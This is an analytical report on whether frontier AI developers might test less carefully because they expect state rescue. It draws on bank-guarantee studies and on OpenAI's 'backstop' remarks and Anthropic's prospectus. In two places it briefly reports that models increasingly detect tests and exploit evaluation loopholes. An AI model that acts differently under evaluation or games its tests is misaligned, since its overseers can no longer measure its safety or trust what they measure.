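# Detecting Moral Hazard in the Safety Conduct of Frontier AI Developers

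## What moral hazard would mean for an AI developer

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance. A cyclist whose policy pays the full price of a stolen bicycle has less reason to buy a heavy lock, or to check that it closed, than an uninsured one. She needn't be dishonest, and she may not notice that her habits have changed. English insurers in the nineteenth century used the phrase with a hint of fraud, but since the 1960s economists have mostly used it to describe the incentive, without implying blame.

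Moral hazard can arise when a government acts as the insurer. Economists have measured it in banks that counted on the state to back them, and it could also affect the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These companies largely decide for themselves how long to test a new model and what safeguards to use. If a company believes the government would shield it from the consequences of a disaster, it may test for less time or spend less on safeguards than it otherwise would. It is hard to tell whether any company has done this, because competition also pushes companies to cut testing and safeguards.

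### The developers and what outsiders can see

A frontier developer trains AI models at the leading edge of general capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. Lawmakers usually define the category by the computing power used in training. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would cover only developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A 2026 Utah bill used the same threshold and put its heaviest duties on developers earning at least $500 million a year.

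Most of these companies have a safety framework, a set of published rules on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it must do when it finds them. Under a typical rule, if tests suggest that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must add certain safeguards before release. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. According to the report, most of these practices remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of them into law. Where no law applies, a company can loosen its own rules.

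A developer's safety conduct is whatever outsiders can observe of its precautions, including frameworks, system cards, testing time, pauses, safeguards and other disclosures. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that the developer usually publishes when it releases the model. Testing time is the number of days between evaluators' first access to the model and its release. Conduct is only a proxy for care. People who watch AI developers are in much the same position as a bicycle insurer, who sees the claim and perhaps the receipt for the lock, and has to guess at the rest.

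### The state as an insurer that charges no premium

Private insurers use several tools to limit moral hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists deductibles that leave part of the loss with the customer, premiums based on risk, monitoring, safety conditions in the policy, and refusal to pay after gross negligence. A state that steps in after a disaster has often used none of these tools. It collected no premium beforehand and may never have inspected anything.

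Even where governments have made the arrangement explicit, they have priced it badly. Trout's examples include the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, through which the federal government reinsures private insurers against terrorist attacks. The program charges roughly flat rates, and only after an attack. Trout cites evidence that it made insurers less careful than comparable schemes abroad did. In nuclear power, Congress worried enough about moral hazard to phase out the government's indemnity for reactor operators and make the industry pool more of its risk.

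A developer's behaviour depends on expected state protection, which is its belief that government will rescue it, shield it from liability or decline to enforce rules against it. A company can hold that belief without any statute or promise, and can keep it despite an official denial.

Politicians talk most about rescue from insolvency. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, US senator Schiff (2026) urges Congress to rule out a bailout. He suspects that AI companies and their investors are gambling that the state will save them as it saved banks in 2008. The gamble he has in mind is building data centres with opaque debt. A developer that expects help after a market crash has a reason to borrow more, but it has a reason to test less only if it expects the same help after an accident it caused.

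Relief from liability means a law or ruling that caps or cancels what victims could claim. Congress is not obviously moving toward such relief. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October 2026 a House Democrat proposed a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers.

Lenient enforcement, where officials know of a breach and let it pass, is the hardest form to observe, because the evidence for it is that nothing happened. A closely related case is a government blocking a rule before it becomes law. The Utah bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according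 to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A developer might infer from this how strictly the federal government would enforce its own rules, but that would be a guess, because opposing a state's bill is quite different from promising to overlook breaches of a law in force.

The three forms also matter at different sizes of loss. Rescue matters only for a loss that could bankrupt the company, whereas lenient enforcement can change behaviour even when no disaster is likely. The draft House resolution against AI bailouts that Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'* described in October 2026 covers more than one form, because it would have Congress refuse failing firms both money and "exceptional regulatory support".

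Companies can also escape part of a loss without government help. If damages exceed everything a company owns, its victims cannot recover the full amount, and lawyers call the company judgment-proof. Trout asked which developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. He concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and that many of the startups plausibly could not, given their 2025 finances. A judgment-proof startup has only a weak reason to take care, even if it expects no help from the government.

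### Charity hazard and its two conditions

Trout uses an older name, "charity hazard", for the effect of expected state help. The argument is that governments cannot credibly commit to letting a critical industry collapse, or to leaving the victims of a great disaster without relief. Companies in such an industry can foresee this. They therefore stand to lose less than society does from the worst outcomes, and take less care to prevent them.

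Trout holds that at least two things must be true before this applies to frontier AI. A disaster large enough to trigger an emergency response from the state must be possible, and the government must see the industry as important enough to the economy or national security to prop up afterwards. He considers the first condition met until researchers can rule out more of the catastrophes that experts warn of, such as an AI system helping a criminal build a chemical or biological weapon, or AI agents bringing down critical infrastructure. He is more cautious about the second, but argues that it looks more likely over time because administrations of both parties have increasingly treated the industry as critical.

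Government help can take forms other than a bailout. Trout includes emergency containment and relief for victims, since the state then pays for damage the developer caused, as well as favourable loans or government contracts that help the industry recover. His own test case, the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, offers the theory little support. The companies at fault did rely on the government's emergency services and funds, but what he calls a cursory look suggests that the charity was quite limited. If investigators could trace an AI accident to one developer, the government might likewise bill that developer for its help. Charity hazard should be stronger where blame is spread across many parties.

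Trout's other caveat is that a disaster might bring a regulatory backlash instead of a rescue. The more a developer expects a backlash, the less reason it has to count on a rescue. Trout describes how the public and regulators turned on the whole American nuclear power industry after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which hurt the industry's profits and expansion. He treats backlash and rescue as mutually exclusive only "to an extent", which seems right, since a government could keep a company's data centres running and still dismiss its managers and rewrite its rules.

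By late 2026, AI developers had new reasons to expect a backlash. In one exit poll at the November midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), which also found support in both parties for making risk frameworks compulsory. Democrats won both chambers, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) records their promises to investigate AI companies. The White House did not change hands, so developers faced a Congress that promised scrutiny and an administration that had fought state rules. Developers may well disagree about which would matter more after an accident.

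Trout works for an AI insurance company and argues for compulsory insurance, so he has an interest in finding distortions that insurers could correct. He is restrained about this one, though. He calls charity hazard in the industry "growing" but omits it from his list of the main forces that push care too low, which prominently includes the race for market share. He has no data on what any developer believes, so his argument gives conditions under which moral hazard could arise but does not show whether it has.

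### A model with one precaution

A little algebra shows why the question is hard to settle by watching developers. Suppose a developer has a single precaution, testing, and must choose how many weeks x to test a finished model before release. It wants to make the following sum as small as possible:

v·x + (1−s)·L·p·exp(−k·x)

The first term is the cost of waiting, where v is the cost of a week's delay. The second is the expected loss from an accident, where L is the size of the loss, s is the share of it that the developer expects the state to absorb, and p is the probability of an accident without any testing. The factor exp(−k·x) lowers that probability as testing increases, and k sets how quickly it falls. With k at 0.2, each week of testing removes about 18% of the remaining risk, so early weeks reduce risk more than later ones.

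One more week costs v and saves (1−s)·L·p·k·exp(−k·x). The developer keeps testing as long as the saving exceeds the cost and stops where the two are equal, which gives:

x* = (1/k)·ln(k·p·L·(1−s)/v)

If the fraction inside the logarithm is one or less, even the first week isn't worth its cost and the developer doesn't test.

If k = 0.2, p = 5%, L = $50 billion, v = $100 million and s = 0, the fraction is 5 and the developer tests for about 8.0 weeks. These numbers are illustrative; nobody has estimated them for a real company. The eighth week costs $100 million and lowers the expected loss by about $112 million, while a ninth would lower it by only about $92 million. By release, testing has reduced the chance of an accident from 5% to 1%.

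If the developer comes to believe that the state would absorb half the loss, s is one half, the fraction drops to 2.5, and testing shrinks to 4.6 weeks. The chance of an accident at release doubles to 2%. This is a simple case of moral hazard. The technology and the danger have not changed, but the developer takes less care because it expects to bear less of the loss.

If s is zero again but v doubles, a week's delay costs $200 million, perhaps because a rival is about to release a similar model. This is competitive pressure, the gain a developer expects from releasing sooner than its rivals or the loss from releasing later. The fraction is again 2.5, and the developer again tests for 4.6 weeks.

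The match is exact because s and v enter the solution only through the ratio (1−s)/v. Halving the top does the same as doubling the bottom, and any mixture with the same ratio gives the same answer. Other changes can shorten testing as well:

| Change from the starting case | Weeks of testing | Chance of an accident after release |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 1.0% |
| The developer expects the state to absorb half the loss | 4.6 | 2.0% |
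| A week's delay costs twice as much | 4.6 | 2.0% |
| The developer expects the state to absorb a quarter, and delay costs half as much again | 4.6 | 2.0% |
| The developer believes p is 2.5% when it is 5% | 4.6 | 2.0% |
| Each week of testing achieves twice as much (k = 0.4) | 5.8 | 0.5% |

The case of the mistaken developer is plausible. Trout argues that founders of technology startups tend to be optimistic and overconfident, and that a young industry that has not yet had a major accident has had little chance to correct these tendencies.

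The last row is a problem for treating testing time as a measure of care. A developer with better tests finishes sooner and releases a safer model, so a fall in testing time is not by itself proof of a fall in safety. There is some reason to doubt that better tests explain much at present, however. Bengio and colleagues found that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations.

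In the same calculation, backlash is an extra cost to the developer after an accident. If the developer expects the state to absorb half of the $50 billion but also expects to lose $25 billion of business to new restrictions, the two cancel and it again tests for 8.0 weeks. An outsider who saw no change in testing time therefore could not rule out that the developer expected protection.

Testing time alone therefore cannot show whether s or v has changed. According to press reports, leading developers rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, and Trout interprets this as a sign of the race for market share. He has independent reasons to think v is high, including investors' valuations in early 2025, which ranged from about 30 times annual revenue for Anthropic to about 800 times for xAI. But a developer that had come to expect more help from the state would have rushed in the same way.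 Distinguishing the two explanations requires more evidence, such as how the developer treats a second precaution that costs money but causes no delay.

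## How moral hazard was measured in German savings banks

Economists who study banks face the same problem, since a bank that lends recklessly may be counting on a rescue or just trying to keep up with its rivals. A 2001 legal change in Germany gave economists an unusually good chance to isolate the effect of state protection. In *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2010) compared how savings banks lent before and after they lost a public guarantee, and concluded that the guarantee had made the banks take more risk.

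### The guarantee and how it ended

German savings banks belong to the local governments of the places they serve. The 452 in the study were small, with average assets of €1.8 billion, and mostly took deposits and lent to households and local firms. Each had its own territory, so they did not compete with one another. By law, the public owners were liable for all of a bank's debts (*Gewährträgerhaftung*) and had to keep it funded well enough to operate (*Anstaltslast*), so a savings bank technically could not become insolvent. The same duties covered the Landesbanken, larger regional banks that belong to the federal states and the local savings banks.

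Private banks thought the guarantee unfair. In December 1999 they argued to the European Commission that it was illegal state aid (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014, *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives*). In May 2001 the Commission proposed changes and gave Germany until the end of September to respond (European Commission, 2001). The two sides surprised almost everyone by reaching a settlement on 17 July.

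The settlement phased the guarantee out. Existing debts stayed covered. Banks could issue guaranteed debt until 18 July 2005 if it matured by the end of 2015, but debt issued later had no guarantee. In most of the study's later years, savings banks could therefore still borrow with state backing but knew it would end. The study largely measures how banks responded to changed expectations, which makes it more relevant to AI developers, who have no formal guarantee to lose.

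The guarantee ended through a negotiated settlement, although Gropp and colleagues describe the change as a court decision. The European Commission's *Verständigung über Anstaltslast und Gewährträgerhaftung* (2001) names the president of the savings banks' own association among the German negotiators. A court order would have made a cleaner experiment, because banks can't bargain with a judge over the terms. Still, the pressure came from private competitors and Brussels, and not in response to a change in the savings banks' lending. If the government had withdrawn the guarantee because savings banks were piling up bad loans, the banks might have become more careful anyway.

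The study examined the end of a guarantee instead of the start of one because governments usually grant guarantees during a financial crisis, and a crisis changes how much risk banks take whether or not anyone protects them. Researchers who compared banks before and after the guarantees of 2008 would struggle to separate the two causes. German savings banks had no major financial crisis between 1996 and 2006. Their small size also helped, because a giant bank that loses its formal guarantee may still expect a rescue as too big to fail, while a small savings bank has much less reason to.

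### A score for each borrower

The savings banks' association supplied annual accounts for the banks and for their business customers. After cleaning, the data covered 87,702 borrowers, mostly small and medium-sized firms, and 230,562 yearly observations. To protect customers' identities, the association linked each borrower only to a group of 5 to 12 banks, so researchers could not tell which bank in the group had made a loan.

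To measure risk they used a version of the Z-score, a formula that Edward Altman published in 1968 to predict corporate bankruptcy. The version for German firms is:

Z = 0.717·(working capital/assets) + 0.847·(retained earnings/assets) + 3.107·(net profit/assets) + 0.420·(net worth/liabilities) + 0.998·(sales/assets)

A higher score means a safer borrower. For example, a firm might have assets of €1 million, working capital of €200,000, retained earnings of €150,000, a profit of €50,000, net worth equal to 40% of its liabilities, and sales of €1.5 million. Its score would be about 2.1, the median in the data. If it had made a €50,000 loss instead and nothing else changed, its score would be about 1.8. The study uses scores calculated from the borrowers' accounts rather than the banks' internal ratings, because a bank might revise its own ratings after losing its guarantee.

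The last column of this table allows for differences in industry, local income, local competition, interest rates and other conditions:

| Savings banks' business loans | 1996–2000 | 2001–2006 | Adjusted change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average borrower's Z-score | 2.36 | 2.56 | up 7.5% |
| Average loan | €582,000 | €504,000 | down 17.2% |
| Interest rate above that on government bonds | 5.94 points | 7.06 points | up 0.46 points |

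These borrowers paid interest rates 0.46 percentage points higher, although safer borrowers would normally pay less. This suggests that savings banks had been charging too little for risk while the state guaranteed them. The paper describes the effects as economically large. That seems fair for loan size, but the 7.5% change in the Z-score is only 0.18 points, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 2.1 in borrowers' scores.

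The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. An early summary on VoxEU, a site where economists present their research, gave changes of 7%, 13% and 57 basis points. In a revision with the same title, Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012) put them at 7.7%, 17.5% and 88 basis points. The abstract of the journal version, *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2014), has no percentages but again reports that the banks reduced credit risk by cutting off their riskiest borrowers. Houben (2014), who summarised the journal article for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, also describes better borrowers, smaller loans and wider interest margins. All three results are consistent in direction, and the change in borrower risk is roughly consistent in size, but the size of the interest-rate effect is much less certain.

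### Comparing one change with another

A comparison of savings banks before and after 2001 cannot show by itself that the guarantee mattered. Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, and every bank might have become more cautious. Difference-in-differences deals with this by comparing the change in affected firms with the change in unaffected firms over the same period:

effect = (affected firms after − affected firms before) − (unaffected firms after − unaffected firms before)

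The subtraction removes the effect of anything that moved both groups equally, such as a recession. It also removes fixed differences between the groups, because the method compares changes, not levels. The result depends on the parallel trends assumption, which is that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the event. Economists can check whether the groups moved together before the event, but they can't observe how the groups would have changed afterwards without it.

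Gropp and colleagues used the method twice, first within the savings-bank sector, where every bank lost the guarantee but some had gained more from it than others. A guarantee is worth most to a bank that takes large risks, so they split the banks by the average Z-score of their borrowers before 2001. The score rose by 0.29 among the riskier banks and by 0.08 among the safer ones, a difference of 0.21 in the direction moral hazard predicts. The riskier banks also raised interest rates by more, though the difference in loan sizes was not statistically significant. Some of the larger rise in Z-scores might have happened anyway, since firms selected for poor scores often score better later. But the two groups had moved in parallel between 1996 and 2000.

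For the second comparison the authors used a control group of 877 other German banks, including commercial and cooperative banks, which had never had the guarantee. They had no borrower accounts for these banks, so they scored the banks themselves. This score, also called a Z-score, adds a bank's average return on assets to its capital ratio and divides the sum by the standard deviation of its returns. It shows how many standard deviations returns would have to fall before losses used up the bank's capital. Because a few banks score extremely high, the authors took logarithms:

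| Bank's own Z-score (logarithm) | 1995–2000 | 2001–2006 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings banks | 3.18 | 3.68 | +0.49 |
| Other German banks | 4.26 | 3.62 | −0.64 |
| Difference between the changes | | | 1.13 |

(The authors calculated the changes before rounding.) Converted back from logarithms, the figure for the typical savings bank rose from about 24 to 40, while the figure for the typical control bank fell from about 71 to 37. Savings banks had been much riskier than their unprotected peers, but the two groups looked similarly risky once the guarantee was being phased out.

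However, more than half of the 1.13 comes from the control group becoming riskier. If the recession hit commercial and cooperative banks harder for some unrelated reason, the method would wrongly attribute that to the guarantee. This score does not allow a test for parallel trends, because each value takes several years of returns to calculate. The comparison among savings banks does not depend on the control group, so the two comparisons together are stronger evidence than either alone.

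Another doubt arises because the savings banks' regional support funds, which help members in trouble, announced in December 2003 that contributions would depend on each bank's risk. The authors therefore split the later period. Borrowers' scores improved by about 0.13 in 2001–2003, before the announcement, and by another 0.15 in 2004–2006. The authors accept that they cannot say how much of the later gain came from the new rules.

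They also found a larger improvement among new borrowers (from 3.09 to 3.59) than among existing ones (from 2.83 to 2.96), and concluded that banks had mainly tightened their standards for new loans. But new borrowers' scores had already risen every year from 1996 to 2000, and continuing that trend in a straight line would predict most of the later increase. The improvement among existing borrowers is better evidence, since their scores were flat before 2001.

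Bond prices provided a check that did not rely on the banks' lending. In the twelve weeks after the settlement, the average yield on 81 savings-bank bonds rose from 45 to 51 basis points above the risk-free rate. The average for 112 control-group bonds went from 108 to 106, which was not a significant change. Those weeks included 11 September 2001, so a comparison group was essential. The rise in savings-bank yields is small and a little puzzling, because these bonds were already on the market and the old guarantee still covered them. Still, it suggests that investors had noticed the change in the guarantee.

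Savings banks also changed how they financed themselves. Deposits, which deposit insurance still protected, grew from 60.0% to 62.8% of their assets, while debt whose holders would now worry about the bank's risk fell from 35.8% to 32.0%. Both shares barely moved in the control group. This supports one explanation of the guarantee's effect, that lenders who could not lose their money had little reason to watch what the bank did with it.

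### How protection can make a firm more careful

A state guarantee can also make a bank more cautious. The economist Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that a bank has more reason to avoid gambles when its charter value, the future profit it would lose by failing, is high. A guarantee raises charter value by letting the bank borrow cheaply. If this effect had dominated in Germany, savings banks would have taken more risk after 2001, but Gropp and colleagues found that they took less.

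The earlier model of a developer choosing how many weeks to test can include both effects. Let V be the developer's charter value, and suppose that an accident would destroy it. The developer then stands to lose (1−s)·L + V, and its best choice is:

x* = (1/k)·ln(k·p·((1−s)·L + V)/v)

With the same illustrative numbers as before and a charter value of $10 billion, the developer stands to lose $60 billion and tests for 9.0 weeks. If it expects the state to absorb half of the $50 billion loss, and the same political favour brings contracts that raise its charter value to $40 billion, it stands to lose $65 billion and tests for 9.4 weeks. If the contracts raise its charter value only to $20 billion, it stands to lose $45 billion and tests for 7.5 weeks. Charter value encourages caution only if the firm would lose its future profits by failing. A government that promised to save the company with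 its owners and contracts intact would also remove this reason for care.

The German settlement produced an example of the charter-value effect. Fischer and colleagues studied the Landesbanken, which lost the same guarantee on the same day, and found that they took more risk. Before July 2001 their corporate borrowers were about as risky as those of other banks. Afterwards they lent to riskier companies and charged them lower interest rates than other banks did. The shift was strongest at the Landesbanken that stood to lose most. These banks also issued large amounts of guaranteed bonds while they still could. Seven of them came to sponsor about 7% of the world market in asset-backed commercial paper, short-term debt that financed mortgage securities and other assets.

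Fischer and colleagues attribute this to the four-year transition. The Landesbanken's expected future profits fell as soon as the news came out, but their lenders had no reason to monitor them more closely until 2005. But the transition can't be the whole explanation, because savings banks had the same four years and became safer. The two kinds of bank also raised money differently, with Landesbanken relying on the bond market and savings banks mostly on insured deposits.

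This difference also raises an objection to the savings-bank study. The German government's council of economic advisers argued in 2004 that the change should not affect savings banks directly, because deposit insurance already covered most of their funding. If so, the banks' clear reaction is odd. More than a third of their funding was neither deposits nor capital, and the cost of that funding could rise with the banks' risk, which partly answers the objection.

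Together, the two studies show that after the same settlement, one set of banks became more cautious and another less cautious. It is therefore hard to predict from theory how an AI developer would respond to state protection, and even the direction of the effect has to be established from evidence.

### Rivals without a guarantee

A guarantee can also change the behaviour of firms that do not have one. In the theory set out in Hakenes and Schnabel's *Banks without Parachutes*, a protected bank borrows cheaply and uses this advantage to expand, for example by offering savers better rates. Its rivals have to match those rates, so their profit margins shrink. With less future profit to lose, they have more reason to take risks.

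*Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2010) tested this using 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in 30 countries. It estimated each bank's probability of a bailout, partly from Fitch's ratings of the outside support banks could expect. It converted Fitch's five grades into probabilities of 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. For each bank, it then added up competitors' shares of the country's banking assets, weighting each share by that competitor's bailout probability.

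Suppose a country has three banks. Bank A holds 50% of all assets and has a 0.9 probability of rescue, Bank B holds 30% and has a probability of 0.5, and Bank C holds 20% and has a probability of zero. Each bank's figure is the sum of its competitors' rescue probabilities, weighted by their shares of assets. Bank C's is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60, so its competitors are heavily protected. Bank A's is only 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

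Banks with higher figures took significantly more risk. Protected banks did not take significantly more risk unless the state owned them. This exception fits the German savings banks, which were publicly owned. The finding is weaker evidence than a response to a change on a known date would be, because it compares banks in a single year, and countries that protect many banks may differ in other ways.

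The savings-bank study's control group consisted largely of the savings banks' competitors, which complicates the comparison. If guarantees push rivals to take more risk, ending one should have made those rivals safer, and the comparison would understate how much the change reduced the savings banks' risk-taking. But the rivals became riskier. They may have taken on customers the savings banks had turned away, in which case the comparison would overstate the effect. The savings banks' share of business lending fell from about 22% to 21% while their rivals lent more, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. A similar problem would arise with AI developers. If one company gained the state's protection and a rival then cut its own testing, the rival could be responding indirectly to that protection.

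### Safer ratios and riskier loans

Regulators and investors usually see summary figures, which can improve while risk grows. *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2014) found this among US banks that received public capital through the government's Troubled Asset Relief Program, which began in 2008. The aid arrived in the middle of the financial crisis, a problem the German study avoided, so Duchin and Sosyura collected banks' applications and compared those that officials approved with those they denied. An earlier version of the paper also used data on individual mortgages and corporate loans to account for changes in demand for credit.

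After receiving aid, banks made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. Their capital ratios still improved, because most of the increase in risk took place within asset classes. A capital ratio compares a bank's capital with its assets, giving riskier classes more weight, but two loans in the same class can get the same weight even when one borrower is far more likely to default. A bank can therefore replace safe loans with risky ones in the same class, earn more interest and report the same ratio.

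Share prices did reflect the risk. Beta measures how strongly a share moves with the whole market, and a share with a beta of 1 moves in step with it. The slides for *Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* report that the aided banks' beta rose from 0.80 in 2008 to 1.01 in 2009, and that risk rose more at banks with weaker internal governance.

The comparison has a weakness, since officials chose which banks to help and the banks they turned down may have differed in ways the data missed. The gap between the reported ratios and the loans does not depend on that choice. A similar gap could arise at an AI developer, which could write stricter rules into its published framework and run less demanding tests under them.

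### The conditions for detection

The savings-bank study worked because five conditions held at once. AI developers meet them only in part.

| Condition | In the savings-bank study | The risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| A dated change from outside the firms | The settlement of 17 July 2001 | The firms' own troubles may explain both the change in protection and the change in behaviour |
| Similar firms that the change did not affect | 877 other German banks | A recession or an industry-wide trend looks like an effect of protection |
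| A measure of risk that the firms do not control | Z-scores from borrowers' accounts | Firms can improve the figure without reducing the risk |
| Protection that was worth more to some firms than to others | Savings banks with riskier borrowers before 2001 | Researchers can't check whether the firms with most to gain from protection responded most |
| Market prices | Yields on 193 bonds | Researchers have no separate sign that anyone believed the protection had changed |

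Researchers can do without one or two of these if they accept stronger assumptions. Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel had no dated change, so they had to assume that their statistical controls captured the other differences between countries. Duchin and Sosyura had a dated change, but it happened during a crisis, so much of their argument depends on how closely the rejected applicants match the successful ones.

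## OpenAI's "backstop" remark and what developers expect from the state

In the testing model, the share of a loss that the state will absorb is the company's own belief, which outsiders can't observe directly. Researchers who compared banks across countries could use Fitch's ratings of the outside support each bank could expect. For AI developers, the evidence is mainly executives' public statements, companies' legal filings to investors, and the interest rates lenders charge. Executives may also talk about government help without expecting any, because doing so could make that help more likely.

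### Friar's remark and the denials

At a Wall Street Journal event on 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, took a question about how the industry would pay for its computing. According to Truthout's *Has OpenAI Become “Too Big to Fail”?*, she said OpenAI was looking for an "ecosystem" of banks and private equity, along with a government "backstop" to guarantee investment in chips and data centres. Under such a guarantee, the state would repay lenders if the borrower could not, so OpenAI could borrow more cheaply. The company reportedly had revenue of about $13 billion a year and planned to spend $1 trillion over five years.

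Friar backtracked on LinkedIn the next day, writing that the word "backstop" had muddied her point. She still held that government had a role and that it understood AI to be "a national strategic asset". This is close to Trout's condition that the government must see the industry as important enough to prop up.

David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, responded that there would be "no federal bailout". He wrote that the country had at least five major developers of frontier models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also posted a denial, saying that the company would not take a bailout and that the market would deal with it if it had bet wrongly. But he confirmed that OpenAI had discussed federal loan guarantees for semiconductor factories, which the government wanted built in the United States.

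Friar's remark is weak evidence that OpenAI expected a rescue. If the company had been certain that the state would back its debts, it would have had less need to ask for a guarantee, though a written guarantee would lower its borrowing costs more than an unwritten one. Robert Weissman of the watchdog Public Citizen speculated that OpenAI had already sounded out the administration and received encouragement.

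Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains more from seeming too big to fail than it would from a bailout. The impression reassures investors who worry about a bubble. It also makes officials who fear a crash hesitate to withdraw support, which helps AI companies seeking favourable treatment on copyright and building permits. On this account, Friar erred by saying openly what worked better as a hint, and her remark forced the White House to rule out a bailout. If Leicht is right, such hints show what OpenAI wanted others to believe.

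Leicht doubts that a bailout was ever likely. The government rescued carmakers in 2008 and 2009 because they employed many people in a politically important state, and Lockheed in 1971 because the armed forces needed it. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California. Other companies could use its chips and data centres. A government that rescued an unpopular industry would also lose votes.

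The denials aren't much better as evidence, because Altman was answering a public outcry and Sacks's post could not bind Sacks himself or a later official. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, agreed with Sacks that technology companies fail all the time and that their staff move on. But this argument only covers the failure of one company. If a market crash left every developer short of money, there might be no healthy rival to take over, and Leicht doubts that OpenAI could collapse without dragging down much of the industry. Albergotti also quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who saw public money as the natural endpoint of treating the race with China as existential. A developer could therefore believe Sacks that it would get no help if it failed alone, and still expect help in a general crash.

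### Loans and accidents

The guarantee Friar described would have covered loans. If one of OpenAI's models had helped someone attack a power grid, the guarantee would not have compensated the victims or stopped them from suing. In the model, it does not change s, the state's expected share of an accident's cost.

A loan guarantee could still affect testing indirectly. With cheap credit, a developer can commit to more computing and may then need revenue from the next model to pay for it. That would raise v, the cost of a week's delay, and outsiders would probably mistake the result for competitive pressure. The guarantee could also lower v, since a company with secure funding can more easily wait.

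In a more relevant comment, published the same week as Friar's remark, Altman told the economist Tyler Cowen that he expected the government to end up as the "insurer of last resort" for AI, though he did not expect it to write insurance policies as it does for nuclear power. In his post of 6 November, he explained that he had meant catastrophes, such as a huge cyberattack using AI, not company rescues.

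Altman, the head of a frontier developer, was talking about accidents and was not obviously asking for anything. But he didn't say whether the government would make the developer pay afterwards, which is what matters most for moral hazard. A company that expects the state to contain a disaster and then recover its costs from the company has no less reason to test. The remark shows that Altman had thought about the state's role in a catastrophe, but not that he expected OpenAI to escape the cost.

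### What the federal government has done

A developer might learn more from the government's actions than from anyone's posts. President Trump revoked his predecessor's more cautious AI policies soon after taking office in January 2025. That July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025, five weeks after Sacks ruled out a bailout, Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome.

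The order directs federal agencies. It cannot override a state's law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and it does not cap what an injured person could claim from a developer. The White House letter against Utah's bill in February 2026 had no legal force, although the bill died. These actions lower the chance that a developer will face new state rules, and a developer might reasonably expect lenient enforcement from an administration that takes them, but they are a poor reason to expect relief from liability.

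By November 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups was suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

The same administration has also hurt AI companies. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for every customer to ensure compliance, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The department later lifted the restrictions. Any protection a developer expects would therefore depend on its standing with the White House, which makes it less reliable than a legal guarantee.

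The government might also take a stake in the companies it protects. It took 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, in return for grants it had already promised. In an opinion column for The Blaze, Horowitz points out that in late 2026 Trump pressed the board of Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, to reinstate its chief executive, and then suggested a federal stake. Horowitz fears that each such step makes it harder for Washington to let investors lose money later. He may be right, but owners who must give up shares in return for help still bear part of the loss, much as a policyholder does under a deductible.

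### Anthropic's prospectus

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus that lists the risks to its business. Investors can sue if the prospectus leaves out something important, so it should be more candid than a social media post. Anthropic filed a draft confidentially in June 2026, and Reuters reviewed it in late September. The company published a version on 26 October, amended it on 2 November and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November.

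Anthropic's draft gave about 80 of its 261 main pages to risk, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*, which relays the Reuters review. SpaceX, which owns xAI, gave risk 38 of 277. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and conceded that it could not fully assess its models' safety because they might detect when they were being tested. The public version kept the warning about catastrophe. In that version, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic also told investors that no single insurer could cover a catastrophic accident, and that the whole insurance industry possibly couldn't either.

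If insurers can't cover the whole loss, Anthropic, the victims or the state must bear the rest. The prospectus is unlikely to mention a state rescue even if Anthropic's managers count on one, so leaving it out wouldn't show whether they expect it. The risk section is for describing what could go wrong, and a company that promised a rescue without any law behind it would risk shareholder lawsuits if the rescue never came.

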